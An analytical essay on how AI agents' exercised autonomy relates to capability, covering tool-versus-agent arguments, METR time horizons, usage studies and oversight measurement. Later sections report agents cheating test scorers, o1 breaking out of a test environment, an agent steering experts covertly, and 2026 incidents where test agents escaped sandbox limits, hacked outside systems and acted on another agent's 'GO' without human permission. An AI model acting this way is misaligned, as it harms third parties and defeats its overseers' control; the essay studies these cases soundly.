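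The third upgrade does create pressure to relax the limit. The agent stops for approval seven times during a job, after steps 10, 20 and so on up to 70. Before the upgrade, it needed help after steps 20, 40 and 60 anyway, so only four stops were purely for supervision; after it, all seven were. If each stop takes 15 minutes, the time the company spends only on supervision rises from an hour per job to an hour and three-quarters. If a manager then raises the limit to 40 steps, the agent's exercised autonomy quadruples without any change to the model, and a regulator who tracked only the model's test scores would miss the increase.

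If each job had only 10 steps, the third upgrade would create no such pressure, because the old model could already finish the job within its limit.

The inequality has two weaknesses. It can count only the steps that the agent completes correctly, because an incompetent agent can keep making mistakes for as long as its owner lets it run. ExxonMobil's rule that capability caps permission exists to prevent this. The inequality also holds only if the limits on the agent work, and they fail if the approver stops reading the requests or the agent finds a way around the approval step.

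### The cost of checking

The idea of a "Tool AI" goes back to the early 2010s, when Holden Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, while an agent would work out the best route and take it. Karnofsky thought very advanced AI could be, and by default should be, a tool in this sense. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that such tools would be unstable in a competitive world. Users of agents would outcompete users of tools, partly because people are slow.

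The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a human overseer accounts for half the time that a trading program takes to reach a decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The same arithmetic applies to office work, where human review takes up a larger share of the total time as models get faster. If an agent writes software in 50 minutes and an engineer reviews it in 10, skipping the review saves a sixth of the total time. If a better model writes the software in 5 minutes, skipping the same review saves two-thirds, and if a still better one takes 1 minute, it saves about nine-tenths.

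Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people contributed by choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. The human players ended up mostly preparing openings.

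Chess is an unusually easy case because every game has a clear result, so players soon found out when human intervention was losing them games. A company, however, often can't tell whether its reviewers are still catching anything important, so it may keep them too long or drop them too early.

The decision also depends on what errors cost. Suppose checking a reply to a customer costs £2, and an uncaught mistake costs £50 on average. If the model gets 10 per cent of replies wrong, checking prevents £5 of losses per reply, so it is worth paying for. If a better model gets only 2 per cent wrong, checking prevents just £1, and a company that looks only at this sum will stop. But the company may also start using the better model for insurance claims, where a mistake costs £1,000. At the same 2 per cent error rate, checking prevents £20 of losses per claim, so it is worth doing even if it costs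 several pounds. A capability gain can therefore remove people from easy work while bringing the AI into harder work that people still need to check. This would explain why Siegel finds the most supervision around some of the most capable systems.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The essay's evidence is fairly old. Besides chess and trading, it cites the US Air Force's struggle to keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Pentagon papers from around 2019 that had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that humans could audit only after they had acted.

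More recent sources agree about the direction. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more agentic and autonomous AI. Aguirre (2025) observes in *Keep the Future Human* that autonomy lagged behind AI's other abilities at the time, and that major companies were devoting vast resources to it and had nicknamed 2025 the "year of the agent". This is good evidence that developers want to sell autonomy, but weaker evidence that customers stop checking as models improve, because that depends on how people behave once they have the product.

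### Training and tools

Training could make systems more independent even if nobody wanted to save on supervision. Rewarding a model for finishing long tasks tends to produce one that plans, recovers from errors and keeps going, because attempts that stop early earn no reward. Evaluation also encourages independence. Feng and colleagues observe that agent benchmarks focus narrowly on how accurately agents complete tasks by themselves, and they think this partly explains why research concentrates on automation. An agent gets no credit on such a benchmark for pausing to ask a sensible question.

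*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective, so engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. Episodes like this show that persistence can lead a model to go beyond what people intended, but not how often this happens or whether it becomes more common as capability increases.

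Gwern argues that agency in training increases capability, because a system that can choose what to try next learns faster than one that studies a fixed set of examples. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human record contained. Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as intelligent as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

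However, most of the "actions" in the essay are very modest, such as a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute or which training example to study next. None of these takes a decision away from a person. AlphaGo learned through millions of its own choices, but it played only when someone started a game. So the argument gives developers a reason to let systems act during training, but that isn't a reason to let them act unsupervised afterwards.

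Tools are a more direct route to autonomy. Gwern argues that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants good directions only as a way to arrive. Stuart Armstrong makes a related argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should use the most effective resources available, including the AI itself. The tool may therefore recommend that its owner use it as an agent.

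A new tool adds to an agent's agency rather than its autonomy, but it also gives the user more actions to approve. Someone might happily confirm three calendar entries a day. Once the agent can also use email, files and payments, the same policy could mean two hundred confirmations a day, and the user will be tempted to approve whole categories at once. A company can counter this by requiring approval for only some tools, so wider access doesn't have to mean less supervision of the actions that matter.

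### Could capable AI remain a tool?

Several researchers reject the idea that AI must become more autonomous as it improves, though they mean different things by it. In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, which seems to date from about 2022, AI researcher François Chollet rejects it on conceptual grounds. Cognitive automation puts human skills and concepts into software, as rules or through training on examples. Cognitive autonomy would mean artificial minds that set their own goals and adapt to situations their creators never foresaw. Chollet classified nearly all existing AI as automation and expected it to remain so as it improved, just as better clocks will never become time machines.

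His claim is right only if systems trained on examples cannot learn to handle situations nobody planned for. At the time he could point to self-driving cars, which had cost about $100 billion over ten years and still worked only in a limited range of conditions. That evidence is now dated, since Zheng and colleagues, for example, rate advanced coding agents as able to plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, and such work involves obstacles that no programmer listed in advance.

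Chollet's "autonomy" also differs from the kind that regulators usually worry about. His scheme classes a driverless taxi as automation, even though it carries passengers through traffic with nobody at the wheel. People can leave machines to run unattended even if the machines never acquire goals of their own. His third category, cognitive assistance, does support Feng and colleagues, because he describes it as the same technology in a different application, such as an image generator built into design software to help with the designer's work.

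In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that highly advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks, such as translation or engineering design. Together they could do everything expected of a superintelligent agent, including developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and Drexler sees no compelling economic value in building a single general agent to do all of this work.

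He also answers the argument about slow human checkers by saying that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its main loop, so they need not hold up every step. He argues too that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, as distinct from tactical ones. This distinction is useful because half a second matters to a trading program, while a company deciding whether to enter a new market can usually give its directors a week to read the analysis.

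For this argument to settle the matter, Drexler would have to show that bounded services can match general agents on cost and convenience, and that the line between tactical and strategic decisions stays fixed. Leading companies are investing heavily in generalist agents, which so far counts against the claim about value. A long series of small tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy that nobody chose. Drexler concedes that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. A forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, makes the same point about safe AI in general. Once someone has built it, others could probably use the same methods to build something unsafe. The comment adds that this danger seems to affect every approach and is hardly a reason to abandon work on tools.

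Physicist Anthony Aguirre agrees with Gwern about the economic pressure and concludes that governments should resist it. He treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separable properties and would prohibit systems that combine high levels of all three. Any system without that combination could be Tool AI. His examples of the least problematic systems are an auction-bidding bot (autonomous but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general but weak and not autonomous) and AlphaGo (capable but narrow and easy to control). Developers could also combine components into a powerful system that people can still monitor.

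In the chapter *Engineering the future*, on the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre sets two conditions for meaningful human control. People must stay centrally involved and keep making the important decisions. Where a system acts autonomously, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do, by giving a probability of failure and justifying that number. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of fairly short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help them do this for much larger ones, perhaps including AI systems themselves.

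Aguirre would have to show that such proofs can cover neural networks with billions of parameters, that tools would deliver most of the benefits people want, and that governments could enforce the prohibition against companies and rival states. He acknowledges that some medical advances would take longer, which he considers a real drawback, and his answer to whether society could manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". Gwern objects that a tool's users have a standing incentive to turn it into an agent, and *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training may produce something agent-like whatever the developer wanted. Aguirre can accept that capability makes autonomy likely, because there would otherwise be little reason to legislate.

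### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build a highly capable model with no goals, which he and his colleagues call "Scientist AI" in a 2025 paper. It would develop theories to explain its data and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. They propose using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more advanced AI safely. They also list cruder ways to make an agent safer: restricting its knowledge to one field, limiting its actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

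*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a newer design. Before training, software would sort the data into established facts and "communication acts". If a blogger writes that a drug is safe, the data would record only that the blogger wrote this, and the model (the "Predictor") would have to estimate whether the drug is safe. The purpose is to stop the model from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

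Training must also ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, explains why with a football example. A Brazilian player who wants to predict a World Cup result correctly could forecast a Brazilian defeat and then play badly on purpose. If training doesn't reward a model for the effects of its predictions, training gives it no incentive to learn to make them come true.

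The Predictor would also screen its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The surrounding software then has it estimate how likely releasing that answer is to cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. If the estimate is 30 per cent, the software withholds the answer.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

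probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of possible Predictors with similar scores on the training objective, before training begins. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If training favoured dangerous Predictors by a factor of a million, the bound would rise to one in a thousand.

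The result depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but have not measured either. They reason that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to occur by chance, and that training contains no signal that would select for them. They suggest checking whether information available to the training process, such as the size of its updates, can identify stand-ins for dangerous Predictors. If it can, C may be large. They specify what the sorting software must do but do not supply a finished algorithm.

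*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that the design would work in theory or in practice and expects it to have the same alignment failures as agents. One difficulty it mentions is that the AI would have to predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design at least avoids that difficulty, because the Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers as long as training doesn't reward it for those effects.

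A remaining objection is that a system that only predicts might lose out economically to systems that act. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can be part of a larger system that searches, runs software and takes actions. Ordinary code that people can inspect would specify the larger system's goals, and the Predictor would check that system's actions. In one example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor is meant to forecast the consequences. Bengio has since shifted his emphasis toward such systems. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says that he had focused a lot on predictors without goals, but that people are demanding and building agents with goals.

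If the design works, it will show that a model can be extremely capable without being an agent, but systems built around that model could still be autonomous. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. A bank could put the same Predictor in software that asks an employee about every payment or in software that never asks.

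## How much autonomy people give to capable agents

A model's test scores do not show how much autonomy it exercises, because people can supervise the same model closely or not at all. Measuring that autonomy requires data on how people use the model, which few companies publish. Researchers have better measurements of what agents can do alone, and people often mistake the best-known of these for a measure of autonomy in use.

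### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long those tasks take people.

To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects the model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, with nobody to help. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

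chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. If an agent had a horizon of five hours and b were 1, it would have an 83 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 20-hour one. It would have at least an 80 per cent chance only on tasks that take a person an hour and a quarter or less.

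The curve is an average over tasks that vary a lot. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly. METR estimated that of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, at nearly five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.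 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure (95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours) and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also had few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found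 that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

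These figures measure how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* treats the horizon as a running time when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. A time horizon also doesn't measure how much people allow an agent to do, because nobody in the test can refuse an action or ask the agent to stop.

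### What people let Claude Code do

In February 2026, Anthropic directly studied how people use Claude. Its researchers examined sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers connect Claude to their own software. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the records themselves, so they had Claude classify them.

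A "turn" in Claude Code starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, ending in early January 2026.

People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted more, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand, so that they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.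 Experienced users may also be giving it harder work.

Claude also limited its own autonomy. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

In the API sample, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a customer's staff might review an agent's work afterwards, where Anthropic cannot see it. The percentages count calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits a file a hundred times has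 a hundred times the weight of an agent that sends a single email.

### Do longer turns show unused capability?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. One of its reasons is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If capability alone determined turn length, each new model should have caused a jump.

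The smooth rise in turn length is weak evidence that growing trust, rather than greater capability, caused it. A capability gain could also look gradual, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and because people take time to switch to a new model and learn what it can do. Even if growing trust explains the whole rise, the longer turns show spare capability only if the work was good. A turn's length measures only how long Claude worked, so a 45-minute turn could have produced something the user threw away.

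The mix of users was also changing, which can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if established users behave as before. If newcomers double the number of turns but have no long ones, the longest 0.1 per cent of all turns is the longest 0.2 per cent of established users' turns, so the percentile falls. Something like this may have happened after mid-January, when the longest turns became somewhat shorter and the user base doubled by mid-February. If many cautious beginners joined before January, the earlier rise among established users could have been larger than Anthropic measured.

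Anthropic also suggests that people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Its *Economic Index* report of June 2026 makes this plausible, because Claude Code users do less backend architecture and debugging at weekends and more AI agent design, trading and gaming. This shows that free time changes the tasks people work on, but not that it makes the turns longer.

The figures on automatic approval are better evidence that trust grows slowly, because they relate autonomy to experience. However, they have a selection problem, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been keen on automation from the beginning, while more cautious people may have stopped using the product. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never wanted.

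Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy. A faster model can do the same job just as independently in a shorter turn, and waiting makes turns longer. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Two other comparisons in Anthropic's study may support the overhang, but both have other possible explanations. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR's list of tested models shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came out during those months, so the staff may have intervened less because the models had improved. Anthropic also compares METR's five-hour horizon for Opus 4.5 with its own 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two are not directly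 comparable, but still takes them as a sign that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which isn't far from 42 minutes. Opus 4.5 would also fail half of such tasks, so a sensible user might want to check on it sooner.

Jellyfish Research analysed Claude Code use among Jellyfish's customers in spring 2026 and found that the median turn lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Anthropic's earlier figure for that percentile was 45 minutes, but Jellyfish defined turns differently, so the rise may not be real. When Opus 4.7 came out, the longest turns on that model spiked above 150 minutes and then settled near 90, within the range of its predecessor. A release can therefore cause a jump, contrary to the pattern in Anthropic's data. The jump didn't last, which suggests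 that people tested the new model's limits and then returned to roughly what they had done before. Jellyfish's research is independent of Anthropic but covers the same product, and no comparable data show how people supervise other companies' agents.

People might also keep agents on short tasks because the agents are worse at real work than at tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a different index of capability, so the ratios should be treated with some caution. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. If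 test scores exaggerate what a model can do in an office, some of the apparent overhang comes from users judging correctly what agents can handle.

Approval habits vary so much among people using the same product that capability cannot be the only influence on how much autonomy models exercise, but Anthropic's evidence does not establish how much more autonomy they could safely use. A better test would randomly assign users of one model to different approval settings, give them similar tasks and compare the quality of the results.

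### When agents wait for people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies a workforce that uses agents very heavily. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. A Chinese news report on the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, explains that this ratio counts only the agents that employees direct and excludes fully autonomous ones. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to one for Anthropic's research organisation.

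Employees who only supervised would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work at six to one, and about three minutes at 19 to one. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they presumably read only part of it.

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents, rose from 10 to 22 per cent. This fits the argument that human review takes up a growing share of the process as models get faster. The employees seem to have responded partly by changing how they supervise, which is different from giving up supervision.

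Agent hours measure how much work agents do, but they are a poor guide to how independently each one works. If six agents each work for ten minutes and then stop for an answer, they produce an hour of agent work, though none has worked alone for more than ten minutes. Waiting time is also hard to interpret. An agent held up by a routine approval probably has unused capability, but an agent may also be waiting for a decision it could not make well, or for its next assignment. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company pays no salary to a waiting agent, so it could reasonably leave many of them idle.

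Some evidence suggests that the extra delegation did not lower quality. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that agent-written code was deleted or reversed about as often as human-written code. They acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Anthropic is also an unusual employer. In an earlier study, it noted that its engineers have early access to cutting-edge tools and work in a relatively stable field. A hospital or law firm with the same models might delegate far less.

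### Measuring autonomy separately from capability

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent is available to help the agent being tested. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent alone. If it passes, it is at L5, the level at which the user only observes. If it fails, the tester runs it again with a user who can approve or reject actions, as at L4. In later rounds the user also gives advice, then shares the work, and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one at which it passes with the least help. Establishing that an agent is at L1 takes five rounds this way, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects.

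In an invented example of what the extra rounds add, a tester gives two bookkeeping agents the same 100 tasks and sets the pass mark at 80. Help never makes either agent fail a task it could do alone.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed alone | 85 | 40 |
| Tasks completed with help | 90 | 90 |
| Tasks completed only with help | 5 | 50 |

The agents would look equally capable in a test that allowed help, but B would look much weaker in a test without it. To interpret the difference, the tester has to know what kind of help B received.

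If the user only clicked "approve" 50 times, B would be at L4, and its model could already do those 50 tasks. Its owner could raise its unassisted score to 90, above A's, by removing the approval step. If the user instead had to explain which account each payment belonged to, B would be at L3 or lower, and removing its requests for help would produce 50 sets of incorrect accounts.

The difference between capability and autonomy matters for safety tests. Feng and colleagues observe that some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. If an agent fails a test of this ability only because it needs one simple approval, it may be about as risky as an agent that passes.

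The procedure has two weaknesses. Raising the pass mark to 90 would take A out of L5 even though A had not changed. The procedure also measures the least help an agent *needs*, which may be less than it asks for. An agent that asks twenty questions but carries on if nobody answers could pass alone and count as L5, although it would consult its user often in ordinary use. An assisted evaluation is therefore best at measuring autonomous capability, and its logs of the user's involvement are better evidence of how the agent was designed to behave.

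Peter Cihon and colleagues have proposed a cheaper approach, inspecting the code of the agent's scaffold. In the email example, an inspector could check whether the program asks for approval before it runs the "send" command, and which other tools it can use. Feng and colleagues accept that this saves money and avoids the risk of running the agent, but consider it only a preliminary check because it does not capture how the agent and its user interact. For agent B, an inspector would find the approval step quickly but could not tell whether the model needed the user's knowledge. If the user can switch approvals off, the inspector would also have to check the settings on the user's machine, because the code allows both options.

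Neither method can detect an employee who approves everything without reading it. That requires records from actual use, which the model's developer may not have. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into a single session, and it cannot see what its customers check afterwards. The company that deploys the agent is better placed to collect these records. A bank could record how long its employees look at each proposed payment and how often they reject one. Two thousand consecutive approvals at two seconds each would suggest that nobody is checking the payments.

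## When AI systems have more say than they were given

Records of how long employees look at each request can reveal careless approval. But even attentive employees can adopt the AI system's view, so that the system largely makes decisions that are formally theirs. An AI agent can also act outside its authority without asking anyone. In both cases, the system's exercised autonomy exceeds its permitted autonomy, the level its designer chose.

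### Experts who followed the agent

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of how far experts keep control of their own judgement. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service helped farms and recommend whether to expand or end it.

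The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible answers each, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that answer honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

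On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's answer 86 per cent of the time. Without any influence from the agent, they would have chosen it 50 per cent of the time, because a coin flip had determined which answer it gave. Assuming that nobody chose an answer just to contradict the agent, it settled 72 per cent of the decisions, or nearly three of the four in an average analysis. The analysts made the other 28 per cent independently and matched the agent's answer by chance in half of them, which accounts for the remaining 14 percentage points.

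Analysts who had already taken a side had limited protection from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, but with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

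The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. The agent's assigned side shifted it by 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, so a difference at least that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if the agent had no effect. But the four earlier decisions also affected the estimate behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations from the sides the coin had assigned. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been correct 61 per cent of the time.

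A manager reading the analysts' explanations would have seen little of the agent's influence. In them, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both answers were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and a human colleague who spoke first might have had a similar influence. Cornelißen compares the result to anchoring, in which the first figure mentioned in a meeting pulls later estimates towards it. In more than three-quarters of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, so many analysts may have had no opinion to give up. The agent also seems to have improved the analyses. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of those done without the agent and 6 per cent of those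 done with it. An employer who removed the agent to protect its experts' independence could end up with much worse analyses.

The trial covered one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience as analysts. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Unlike an ordinary agent, the agent in the trial was told to take a side, but an agent without that instruction still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of test runs. An ordinary agent may argue less insistently, but it still leans consistently one way. Many teams using the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement.

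Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. A designer can give the expert the final decision but cannot guarantee that the expert will make it independently. Time records would not reveal a lack of independence, because the analysts in the paper worked on the problem for an hour.

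Designers control how an agent gives advice. It could make the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before offering its own. An employer could also repeat the experiment on a small scale, with the staff's general consent, by having the agent argue for a randomly chosen side in some low-stakes decisions. If the staff tended to choose the side the agent argued for, the employer would know that their approval was weak evidence of independent judgement.

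### Agents outside their authority

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had given the agents no general internet access and meant each to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past both limits in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they obtained some private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

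Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

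The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than that the model had malicious goals of its own.

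Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete legitimately. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found answers by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

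The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. Some refused to take part. One stopped because its task did not authorise it to touch Hugging Face, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, although no person had given permission. Requiring an agent to wait for approval is of little use if another agent can give it.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to seven questions and a fixed period, and it could redact the published text. Wijk and colleagues report that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not query the internal model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that its assessments of the agents may be too charitable. Their remit did not include how training had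 produced the behaviour. Their conclusion about motive is therefore more reliable as an account of what the agents wrote than as an explanation of why they behaved that way.

OpenAI's agents also affected people who had nothing to do with AI testing. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes more than 15,000 reported edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed them because it considered the episode similar to ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 30 agent edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

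In a smaller incident in May, Google's Gemini entered websites belonging to three companies during a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model guessed login details for sites it took to be part of the test and stopped in all three cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google called this "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, the term for an AI system failing to follow human intentions. Google disclosed the incident only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the test was apparently misconfigured and that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

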